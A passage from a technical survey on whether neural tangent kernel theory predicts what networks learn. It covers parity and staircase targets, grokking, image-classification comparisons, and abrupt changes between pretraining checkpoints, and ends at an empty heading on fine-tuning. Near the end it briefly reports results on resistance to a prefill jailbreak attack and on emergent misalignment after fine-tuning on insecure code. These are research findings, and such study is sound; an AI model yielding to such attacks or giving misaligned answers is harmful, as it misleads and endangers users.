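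The examples contain enough information to identify the right parity. A wrong parity agrees with the label of a random example half the time, so the expected number of wrong parities that agree with all of the first 20 labels is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. A program that checks every triple of bits would therefore almost always find the right one.

The difficulty comes from fixing the kernel before knowing the target. If the kernel were K(x, x′) = χ(x)χ(x′) for the correct parity χ, a single labelled example would be enough. But a kernel that gives more weight to one triple of bits must give less to others, and the tangent kernel of a very wide, fully connected network with random weights treats all triples equally. That kernel is rotation-invariant, and *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) points out that any rotation-invariant kernel has the same eigenvalue for all parities of the same number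 of bits.

### How gradient descent finds the relevant bits

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained ordinary networks on this problem, including three-bit parities of 50-bit inputs. They then systematically varied the input length from 10 to 30 bits and the parity size from two to four bits. With the best of four learning rates, all 15 main network configurations, some with only one hidden unit, reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials. In most configurations, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly.

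The gradient contains a weak signal from the start about which bits belong to the parity. For a hidden unit that computes σ(w · x), the gradient for the weight of bit i is proportional to the average of χ(x) · xᵢ · σ′(w · x), where χ(x) is the parity, a product of k bits. If bit i belongs to the parity, xᵢ cancels its copy in χ and leaves a product of k − 1 bits; otherwise the product has k + 1 bits. A smooth function of a weighted sum usually correlates better with a product of fewer bits, so the relevant weights receive a larger gradient. This signal has size about d^(−(k−1)/2), which is 1/d for three-bit parities. Detecting a signal of size 1/d in noise of order one takes about d² examples.

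To learn a parity of k out of d bits, a network needs about d^(k−1) examples, only one factor of d fewer than the roughly d^k a fixed kernel needs. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that two-layer networks can achieve this with batches of about d^(k−1) examples, using a variant of SGD that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Further large savings are unlikely, because any method that learns only from noisy averages over the data needs a number of averages that grows as d^k. For parities over arbitrary sets of bits, including large ones, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with a little noise cannot learn them from random starting weights in a polynomial number of steps.

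The abrupt drop in error is more predictable than it looks. When Barak and colleagues repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples, the runs succeeded at similar times. None of a million trials succeeded unusually early, whereas some would have under a random search. The loss can't be used to predict the drop, but the largest distance any weight has moved grows steadily beforehand.

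### Targets that depend on one direction

Feature learning gains much more when the target has structure that shows up in the gradient early in training. Suppose the target is f(x) = σ(w* · x), where w* is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions. This target varies only along w*. A network can turn its first-layer weights towards w*, whereas a rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so it has to learn the polynomial components of f across the whole space.

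*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) compares rotation-invariant kernels with a single unit trained by gradient descent. When the number of examples n is well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), where d is the input dimension, a kernel learns only the part of the target that polynomials of degree ℓ can express. For example, it learns only the linear part when n is well between d and d². Gradient descent reaches an error of about (d log d)/n, which becomes small once n is well above d log d. The comparison considerably favours gradient descent, however, because the unit already has the target's nonlinearity σ and only has to find the weight vector w*.

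### Staircase functions

Some targets become learnable because their simple parts help with their complicated parts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits among d:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃ and h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Any fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network trained by SGD learns h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d, but cannot learn h₁ from that many.

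The reason is visible in a single hidden unit σ(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + u₃z₃) whose weights start near zero. While the network's output is still small, the push on uᵢ is proportional to the average of h(z) · zᵢ · σ′(u · z). Expanding σ′ around zero for the target h₂ gives, to leading order:

- u₁ receives a push of σ′(0), because z₁ appears on its own in the target.
- u₂ receives a push of σ″(0)u₁, which is zero until u₁ has grown.
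- u₃ receives a push of σ‴(0)u₁u₂, which is zero until both of the others have grown.

The network learns z₁, then z₁z₂, then z₁z₂z₃. For h₁ alone, the push on u₁ is σ‴(0)u₂u₃, and the pushes on u₂ and u₃ have the same form. If all three weights start at zero, they stay there. In a real network they start at about 1/√d, so the push is about 1/d, as in the parity problem above.

In a network that learns features, adding z₁ and z₁z₂ to the labels can determine whether training finds the z₁z₂z₃ component at all. A fixed kernel cannot reproduce this dependence. When the starting output is zero, the kernel's prediction is linear in the labels, so its prediction for a sum of two targets is the sum of its predictions for each one alone. Adding z₁ and z₁z₂ therefore neither improves nor worsens its estimate of the z₁z₂z₃ component.

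In a later paper, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difficulty of a target by its leap. Arrange the terms of the target in the best possible order and count how many new bits each term introduces. The leap L is the largest of these counts. They conjecture that SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps, or about d if L is 1, with a fresh example at every step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

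| Target | Leap | Examples for a fixed kernel | Examples for SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d⁴ | d |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d⁴ | d |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | d⁴ | d² |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d⁴ | d³ |

The training loss of such a network falls in steps. It plateaus before the network learns each new group of bits, and the plateaus are longer before larger leaps. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks and a class of targets on Gaussian inputs. Their proof assumes that the layers are trained separately and that the gradient steps meet some restrictions. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments.

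The 2022 result for a leap of 1 assumes uniformly random bits, a fixed number of relevant bits, fresh examples and a scaling that permits feature learning. It also has exceptions, such as the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄. This target has a leap of 1, but it stays the same if z₁ swaps with z₂ and z₃ with z₄. Training preserves that symmetry, so it never separates the pairs. Changing the coefficients by almost any small amount removes such exceptions.

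### One large gradient step

A network can gain an advantage over fixed kernels in a single update. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analyse a two-layer network trained on a target that depends on one direction β* of a Gaussian input. The number of examples, the input dimension and the width all grow in proportion. They take one gradient step on the first layer, freeze it, and then fit the second layer to new examples by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).

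The first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix and moves every hidden unit along the same direction, by an amount proportional to the unit's output weight. That direction is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, which approximates the relevant feature, β*, as long as the target has a linear component.

At this ratio of examples to inputs, ridge regression with the network's starting kernels, or with any of a broad class of rotation-invariant kernels, cannot beat the best linear function of the input. Whether a gradient step overcomes this limit depends on its size. A step with a learning rate that stays constant as the width grows improves on the random starting features but still cannot beat the linear function. If the learning rate grows as the square root of the width, each hidden activation changes by about as much as its original size, and the network can then learn nonlinear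 parts of the target. When the network and the target both use the error function as their nonlinearity, the remaining error falls in proportion to d/n.

The proven advantage over a fixed kernel requires the number of examples per input dimension to exceed some constant, and it covers only certain pairs of nonlinearities. Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation will usually take more than one gradient step, even when the target depends on a single direction.

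### Grokking as a passage from lazy to rich training

In the cases above, the network learns features from the start. A network that starts lazy may learn them only long after fitting its training data, and its late improvement on new inputs is the grokking seen earlier in diagonal networks. The best-known example is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers a and b below some p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

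Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, reproduce grokking in a model simple enough to analyse. Each hidden unit computes h + (ε/2)h² from its weighted input h, and the target is the square of the input's component along one direction. The starting kernel has eigenvalue 1/d for linear functions and only 2ε/d² for quadratic ones, where d is the input dimension. Lazy training, which keeps this kernel fixed, needs about d²/(2ε) examples to learn the target, while a network that learns features needs closer to d. With a number of examples between these two, the lazy solution does badly on new inputs, but the network can find a better one by learning features.

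In that range, the network first fits the data with a mostly linear function, and the test error rises. Its weights then gradually line up with the target direction, and the test error falls. Multiplying the output by a larger constant makes training lazier and lengthens the delay before the test error falls, while a small enough constant removes the delay. When the parameter ε is small, the starting kernel suits the task badly, so the delay is longer, but the final test error is lower because the network has to learn better features.

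The starting kernel can also indicate which tasks will show grokking. Kumar and colleagues used the starting kernel's eigenvectors, ranked by decreasing eigenvalue, as training labels. Training and test error fell together with the first eigenvector, the network grokked with the 70th, and it never generalized from the data available with the 100th. The kernel distinguished these outcomes even though the network later left the lazy regime, but the theory gives no precise formula for the delay before generalization or the number of examples required.

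These experiments also bear on a rival explanation, that grokking is due to weight decay and shrinking weights. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay while the overall size of the weights increased. They also eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, with its usual optimizer and loss, by changing only the output scale. Weight decay still matters in many cases, including Nishiyama and Imaizumi's diagonal networks, and *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) states that it can trigger or speed up the transition. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

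### Learned features in the changing kernel

Once a network leaves the lazy regime, its starting kernel no longer describes it, but its current kernel may reveal what it has learned. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested this on modular addition because researchers already know how trained networks solve it. The networks represent the inputs a and b as sines and cosines of various frequencies and combine these into waves that depend on a + b.

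Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on 70 per cent of the pairs (a, b) of numbers below 29. After training, the empirical tangent kernel had two distinct blocks of 56 large eigenvalues. The eigenvectors in the block with the larger eigenvalues matched the waves in a and b separately, and those in the other block matched the waves in a + b and a − b. The overlap with the a + b waves was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

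The two blocks appeared at different times. The waves in a and b were present in the kernel before training, so one could perhaps have predicted from the starting kernel that the network would use them. The match with a + b was weak at the start and rose smoothly, fastest around when test accuracy began its sudden climb. A one-layer transformer gave similar results but used only a few frequencies, which varied with the random seed. In one run it used two, and the leading eigenvectors for its output layer matched the corresponding a + b waves with a score of 3.97 out of 4.

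Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. Lin tested whether the kernel's leading eigenvectors could identify grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. For 13 of 14 properties, the eigenvectors did this better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations. For nouns, the best eigenvector ranked a random noun example above a random non-noun example 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 96.4 per cent for the best activation direction.

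These results are correlational, because Lin did not alter the model along these eigenvectors to test whether its behaviour would change. The method also identifies features as a network acquires them or afterwards, so it is better suited to monitoring training than to forecasting it.

### When feature learning changes scaling laws

Feature learning does not speed up every task equally. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) ask when it changes the exponent of a scaling law, the power of training time at which the loss falls. They describe each task by a number β, which measures how much of the target lies along the starting kernel's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. A task is easy if β is greater than 1, which means that the target belongs to the kernel's function space, the set of functions that the kernel can represent with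 finite total weight. On hard tasks, where β is below 1, the target lies outside that space and a kernel can approximate it only slowly. According to Bordelon and colleagues, hard tasks are more typical of real data.

In the lazy limit, with a very large model and large batches, the loss falls as t^(−β). Feature learning makes the kernel grow as training proceeds, which has the same effect as running a fixed kernel for longer. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the effective training time in their model is about t + γt^(2−χ), where γ sets the speed of feature learning. On a hard task the second term eventually dominates. The loss then falls as the effective time to the power −β, so

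χ = β(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1 + β)

For β = 0.4, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.4 to 0.57. Cutting the loss to a tenth would take about 56 times as much training with feature learning, compared with about 316 times in the lazy regime. The exponent can nearly double when β is very small. On an easy task the first term dominates, so feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor and leaves the exponent at β.

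The model is a two-layer linear network built on the starting kernel's eigenfunctions. It can strengthen or weaken combinations of its starting features but cannot create features outside their span. The limit that model size places on the loss also keeps the same exponent. Still, the formula correctly predicted how the test loss would fall in many experiments with nonlinear networks. A starting kernel can therefore help forecast the loss of a network that learns features, even when kernel regression would give the wrong answers to individual inputs.

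### Can a kernel model transfer what it has learned?

Language models depend on transfer, because fine-tuning reuses what they learned in pretraining. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 Alignment Forum post, argues that kernel models cannot explain this transfer. ("GP" stands for Gaussian process, a related model of infinitely wide networks.) Hidden units do not change in the infinite-width limit, so any useful unit, such as a car detector, would have to exist in the random starting network. Training on one task would then produce no new features to reuse on the next.

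In the comments, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether the claim about hidden units held beyond a single gradient step, but accepted that it did after a reply cited a proof in the original tangent kernel paper. He then suggested that features might be combinations of many units, whose tiny changes could add up. According to the reply, some combinations do change, including the one that forms the output, but almost all others do not. Wentworth had in mind combinations found by principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which activations vary most. Yang and Hu's result counts against this suggestion, because principal component analysis depends only on similarities between hidden representations, and these similarities stay fixed in the limit.

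Wentworth's objection about transfer was stronger. Training on an old task changes the starting outputs for the new one, and when many solutions fit the new data, the starting point affects which one training finds. The reply was that this does happen but is the weakest possible form of transfer, because the old function helps only if it relates to the new task in exactly the same way.

A small example supports the reply. Suppose the new task has one training point, whose kernel value is 1 with itself and 0.5 with a test point. After training on the old task, the model outputs 1 at both points. If the new label is y, the kernel formula gives a test output of 1 + 0.5(y − 1).

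| | New label 1, correct test answer 1 | New label −1, correct test answer −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, no earlier task | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fixed kernel, after the old task | 1 | 0 |
| Kernel value between the points raised to 1 by the old task | 1 | −1 |

With a fixed kernel, the old task helps when the new labels agree with it and hurts when they have the opposite sign. If the network has also learned from the old task to treat the two points as similar, with a kernel value of 1 between them, it gets the new task right in both cases.

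Wentworth also argued that kernel models seemed to match real networks on many tasks, so if they could not learn features, features would apparently matter little for good performance, which he found implausible. The reply cited measurements in which the performance gap between kernel models and real networks grew with the difficulty of the task, and Wentworth moved moderately towards the post's view. He had also found a study that appeared to show transfer with a tangent kernel. A closer reading showed that the kernel had been computed from the weights of a network already trained in the ordinary way, so it already included learned features.

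### Starting the linear theory later

That study suggests that the linear theory is useful after features have formed. The proofs for staircase functions and for the single large step both divide training into two phases. The first layer learns features in an initial nonlinear phase. Then only the output weights train, and the network is exactly linear in those weights. Abbe and colleagues complete the staircase proof by showing that the kernel from the first phase has no zero eigenvalues on the relevant bits, so every remaining error shrinks exponentially.

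A kernel computed from random weights cannot capture the effects of the nonlinear phase, including cases where learning one part of a task makes another part learnable. A kernel computed after that phase can capture them, and the formula for linearized training may then be accurate for the rest of the run. Obtaining this kernel requires either running the nonlinear phase first or having a theory of it for the task in question. The parity bound also applies to the new kernel. If later tasks are as varied as the 19,600 parities, and the earlier training has not singled out the features they need, no kernel fixed at that point can learn most of them from a small number of examples.

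## Do fixed kernels predict networks trained from scratch?

On parities and other artificial targets, a network that learns features can beat every fixed kernel by a wide margin. On natural images, a kernel computed at the start of training can come close to a real network's accuracy, and for some architectures it does better. But in studies that varied the amount of training data, the network's accuracy improved more with additional data than the kernel's did. The kernel also predicts what a network learns first better than it predicts the end result of training. Computing the full kernel is usually infeasible for language models, so the evidence about pretraining is less direct.

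### Accuracy on images

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient algorithm for the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time. They ran kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and compared it with finite networks of the same design. Some of the designs used pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before the output layer. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

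| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, about ten points more than any earlier fixed kernel and 5.5 points less than the corresponding network. The shallowest kernels were more accurate than their corresponding networks. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but left the kernel's unchanged, so the kernel's accuracy did not predict how much depth would help the network.

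Arora and colleagues also suggested choosing between architectures by running the kernels on only 2,000 images, because the kernels' accuracies correlated strongly with those of the trained networks. Much of that correlation comes from pooling. On the 2,000 images, the kernel for the 3-layer design with pooling was more accurate (49.7 per cent) than the kernel for the 21-layer design without it (42.5 per cent), but the trained networks ranked in the opposite order.

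The following year, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, starting from small learning rates and squared loss, the conditions most favourable to the theory. A fully connected network reached 46.2 per cent and its infinite-width kernel 58.3. Unlike the kernel's average prediction, a single network's output depends partly on its random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks raised accuracy to 58.1 per cent, so random variation accounted for nearly all of the gap. For a convolutional network with pooling, the kernel did worse than the network, scoring 77.0 per cent against 80.6 for a single network and 85.2 for the average of 64.

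Ordinary training practices widen the difference. The convolutional network without pooling started at 60.7 per cent, below its kernel's 66.8. Weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping together raised it to 77.5. Weight decay and a large learning rate break the correspondence with the kernel even in wide networks.

Testing whether a kernel predicts a network requires comparing their outputs on the same inputs, because high accuracy does not show that the kernel describes the network. In the same experiments, a kernel that corresponds to training only the output layer usually classified images better than the tangent kernel, even though the tangent kernel describes training every layer.

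Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, made that comparison for two classic image networks, LeNet and AlexNet. Their study is also the origin of the often-quoted accuracy gaps of 0.5, 13 and 18 per cent, which are percentage points and belong to networks much wider than usual:

| Data | Network | Width | Linearized | Ordinary | Gap |
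|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet | normal | 93.2 | 99.2 | 6.0 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 60 times normal | 98.9 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | normal | 42.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 60 times normal | 65.6 | 78.8 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet subset | AlexNet | normal | 35.2 | 53.8 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet subset | AlexNet | 4 times normal | 39.2 | 57.0 | 17.8 |

The ImageNet subset has ten kinds of snake and 500 test images, and each figure comes from a single run. An accuracy near 50 per cent on 500 images has a standard error of about two points, so the last two gaps are indistinguishable.

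The linearized networks also failed to fit their training data. At normal width, linearized LeNet classified only 42.9 per cent of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. Some of the gap is therefore due to slow optimization rather than the limits of a fixed kernel. Raising the linearized AlexNet's learning rate tenfold cut its gap at the larger width from about 21 points to 18. Lee and colleagues had the same problem in their 2020 study. Their linearized network with pooling still misclassified more than a tenth of its training images after 10 million steps. It scored about 70 per cent on test images, well below the infinite-width kernel for the same architecture.

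Samarin and colleagues also followed the output for individual MNIST images during training. At normal width, the outputs of the ordinary and linearized networks diverged immediately, though the gap was smaller in wider networks. So even on this easy dataset, the linear theory did not track a standard network's outputs for individual images.

### More data widens the gap

A comparison at one dataset size can mislead, because the order of two models may flip at another. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the error falls as the number of training examples n grows. They fitted the test error to a power law, n^(−β), for a convolutional network that learned to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic photographs. They did the same for its two kernels at the start of training:

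| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical tangent kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the training procedure. Its exponent was 0.333 when they tripled the learning rate and 0.262 when they cut it to a tenth of its original value. The exponent was 0.294 when they used the whole dataset at every step, and 0.292 when they trained to convergence instead of stopping at the best moment.

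Some theories allow the tangent kernel to change but hold its higher-order counterparts fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that these counterparts also change significantly, and that their values at the starting weights are not enough to match the trained network.

The amount of data a network needs before it outperforms its kernel varies by task. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) found that the kernel of a wide ResNet performed about as well as the network on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 images. On staircase functions, the network began to outperform the kernel after about 1,000 examples and reached errors orders of magnitude smaller. Good agreement on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that a kernel would predict the same network trained on a large one.

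### Kernels taken after some training

A kernel computed partway through training can include features the network has already learned. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly this happens. They trained a ResNet normally on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then linearized it at its current weights and trained only the linearized model from there.

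A model linearized after three or four epochs of normal training made at most a third as many errors as one linearized at the start. One linearized after 30 to 90 epochs essentially matched a network trained normally for all 200. Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, likewise found that for some pairs of dataset and architecture, a classifier using the kernel from a few epochs into training was much more accurate than one using the starting kernel.

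The first few epochs also determine which solution the network reaches. Fort and colleagues made pairs of copies of a network at different points in training, then continued training each copy on its own random sequence of batches. Copies made very early ended in separate low-loss regions of weight space, with a barrier of higher error between them. Copies made after two or three epochs ended in the same region and disagreed less on test images. A forecast made before that point would need to account for the order of the training data, as well as its content, to predict the network's answer to a particular image.

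The linear approximation improved at about the same time. Fort and colleagues compared linearized training with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, both starting from the same weights. Ordinary training did better when those weights came from the first few epochs, but its advantage disappeared along with the barrier. From then on, the linearized model described low-learning-rate training well, though not training at the larger learning rates that people normally use.

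Studies disagree somewhat about when the kernel has learned enough. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, the kernel changed rapidly for a few epochs and then moved at a slow, constant speed. Vyas and colleagues found realistic settings in which the kernel's performance improved at a steady rate through most of training. They also took kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images and used each kernel to learn from 500 examples. Kernels from networks trained on more images did better. But a kernel taken after training on any fixed number of images still had a worse scaling exponent than the network. The best time to linearize therefore depends on how much data the run will use.

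### What a network learns first

A fixed kernel may predict the order in which a network learns patterns even if it predicts the wrong final accuracy. The order depends only on which eigenvalues are larger, and the network's kernel has changed least early in training.

For some networks, the early order follows from simple statistics of the inputs. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, for a class of well-behaved input distributions, a two-layer fully connected network initially learns almost as a linear model of its inputs would. This is a stronger statement than linearity in the weights alone. The proof shows that the starting kernel is close to

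K(x, x′) ≈ a + b (x · x′)

where a and b are constants. It does not need the enormous widths that many tangent-kernel proofs assume. The paper also argues, with supporting experiments, that the same simplicity can persist in deeper and convolutional networks.

With this kernel, the variance of the data sets the speed of learning. Suppose the inputs average to zero and vary independently along two directions, with four times as much variance along one as along the other. The kernel eigenvalues for the two directions then also differ by a factor of four. By the time training has removed 90 per cent of the error along the first direction, it has removed

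1 − 0.1^(1/4) ≈ 44 per cent

of the error along the second. One could calculate this from the inputs before choosing any starting weights.

Fixed kernels can also rank some tasks by how hard they are for a network to learn, even when the kernel performs much worse than the network, as in Kumar and colleagues' grokking experiments. The ranking can fail on targets such as staircase functions, where learning one pattern makes another learnable.

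### Large kernel changes without good generalization

Göring and colleagues argue that the amount the kernel changes during training does not show how much a network gained from learning features. They separate the strength of feature learning, meaning how far the internal representations move, from the quality of the features, meaning how much they help on new data. One of their measures of strength is one minus a normalized similarity between the tangent kernels before and after training. They measure quality by the test error of the starting kernel minus that of the trained network.

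A test of the measures of strength compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that could help on new inputs, so a measure that tracks feature quality should distinguish the two cases. On CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish them. On staircase functions, it did with about 3,000 or more examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and left the generalization error largely unaffected.

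Measures based on the last hidden layer, or on how many dimensions each feature occupies, were also unreliable. In one comparison with 20,000 examples, the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with correct ones, but the final layers gave no useful guide to performance.

These experiments show that the amount a network's kernel changes is not enough to tell whether the network generalizes. A network whose kernel has changed a great deal may have learned a useful rule or merely memorized noise, and a network can generalize well with little change if its starting kernel already suits the task. The experiments do not suggest that feature learning is unimportant, since networks outperform their kernels by orders of magnitude on the same staircase functions.

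### Which eigenvalues drive pretraining

For a language model, the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples is far too large to compute. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, avoid it by extracting a single number from ordinary gradients. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the loss by about −η‖∇L‖². They split the squared gradient into three factors:

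‖∇L‖² = ‖g‖² · T · P

The vector g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each output, so ‖g‖² reflects the size of the remaining errors. T is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues and measures how sensitive the outputs are overall to the weights. P, the "spectral position", is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, each divided by T. Each eigenvalue's weight is the share of g that lies along its eigenvector. If P is close to 1, the loss is falling along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and if P is close to 0, along those with very small ones.

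In the two-point example from the introduction, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so T is 4 and the fractions are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the labels are (1, 0) and both outputs start at zero. The error is at first split equally between the two eigenvectors, so P is 0.5. The error along the first eigenvector shrinks three times as fast, so P falls to 0.31 at time 0.5 and 0.26 at time 1, and approaches 0.25. P falls even though the kernel stays fixed, because almost all the remaining error lies along the second eigenvector.

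P is the squared gradient divided by both ‖g‖² and T, all of which can be calculated from the gradients of individual examples. Measuring P during training less than doubled the computation required.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2 architecture models of several sizes on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5M images. These runs were far smaller than the pretraining of a commercial model. In both tasks, P fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in the smaller models but kept falling in the larger ones, which also reached lower losses. They propose that this happens because larger models can keep learning from weak patterns, which have small eigenvalues, after smaller models have stalled.

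The kernel also did not stay fixed. T grew roughly tenfold during full training, but stayed constant when only the last layer of a random network was trainable. This growth partly offset the fall in P, so the loss fell faster than it otherwise would have. When Nikolaou and colleagues froze all but the last layer, models with pretrained layers reached lower values of P than models with random layers, at every size and on both tasks. Learned features therefore seem to help a model learn the weaker patterns. P also dropped suddenly in some runs, and they interpret these drops as the network reorganizing its features.

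This account needs the weights at each step of training. P is also a single average, so it cannot be used to identify which behaviour a model is acquiring. Two models could learn from equally small eigenvalues and acquire entirely different patterns. The formula for the change in loss assumes plain gradient descent, but these models were trained with the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight.

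### Do wide and narrow networks learn alike?

If networks of different widths learned the same things in the same order, a developer could train a small model and use it to predict the behaviour of a large one. Whether they do depends on how the weights and learning rate scale with width.

Vyas and colleagues used the scaling under which an infinitely wide network becomes a fixed kernel. Over practical widths, width made little difference to the scaling exponent, which was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024. Both are well above the infinite-width kernel's 0.213. At a fixed training set of 4,000 images, however, the network's test error first fell with width and then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer in a second task with 1,000 images, where they could train much wider networks. Under this scaling, the infinite-width limit therefore does not predict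 that networks perform best at intermediate widths.

μP scaling is meant to avoid this problem by keeping the strength of feature learning constant as width grows. Nikolaou and colleagues repeated their measurements on image classifiers with μP, and the larger models still reached lower spectral positions. A small model trained under μP may therefore stop before it reaches patterns that a larger one learns. The comparison covers only image models and one summary number, so it does not show whether small and large models give the same answers to individual inputs during the part of training they have in common.

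### Abrupt changes between pretraining checkpoints

The pretraining loss of a language model usually falls smoothly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's behaviour develops smoothly too. They used released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, from two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus.

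One test gives the model a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new problem such as 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that copies the pattern continues the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such reversals "mode-hopping".

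They found it in several other kinds of test. In one, the prompt contained about 90 unremarkable facts about a historical figure, and the model had to identify the figure and answer further questions as that person. For one figure, the same model gave the right name about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on questions that needed a further step of inference swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints.

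Several simple explanations for the swings do not fit. Scores on ten common benchmarks remained stable, so the model's overall ability was not rising and falling. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, so they were not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. One more training step barely changed the results, even with a large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

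One step changes little, but this is compatible with the step-by-step account because billions of tokens separate neighbouring checkpoints and many small updates can add up. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevails. As evidence, they continued pretraining from one checkpoint on data selected to favour either copying the pattern or doing the arithmetic. Each selection made the model more stable in the intended direction, whereas with randomly chosen data it kept switching between the two. This was a small experiment on a single test, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

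A model can also switch at different times on different tests. Across checkpoints, results on two film-review datasets with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43. Such correlations were higher in larger models, which also generalized more often. On some tests, the 7-billion-weight OLMo3 model stayed with the superficial answer throughout pretraining while the 32-billion-weight model switched back and forth, so the smaller model's behaviour would have been a poor predictor of the larger one's.

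The choice of checkpoint also affects the results of later training. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick one OLMo3 checkpoint that generalized well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that generalized badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on difficult science questions and the later one 29.8 per cent. After general training that included safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53 per cent and the later one 21 per cent for resistance to an attack in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reply.

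Fine-tuning on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, poses the most direct problem for forecasting behaviour. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions changed. It rose for some checkpoints and fell slightly for others, and the change switched sign repeatedly as pretraining went on. The fine-tuning data alone therefore does not determine even the direction of the effect, and neither the pretraining loss nor the usual benchmarks would have predicted it for a given checkpoint. An empirical tangent kernel computed at each checkpoint might predict the direction, since it depends on the current weights, but these behavioural tests do not show whether it does.

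## How close to linear is supervised fine-tuning?

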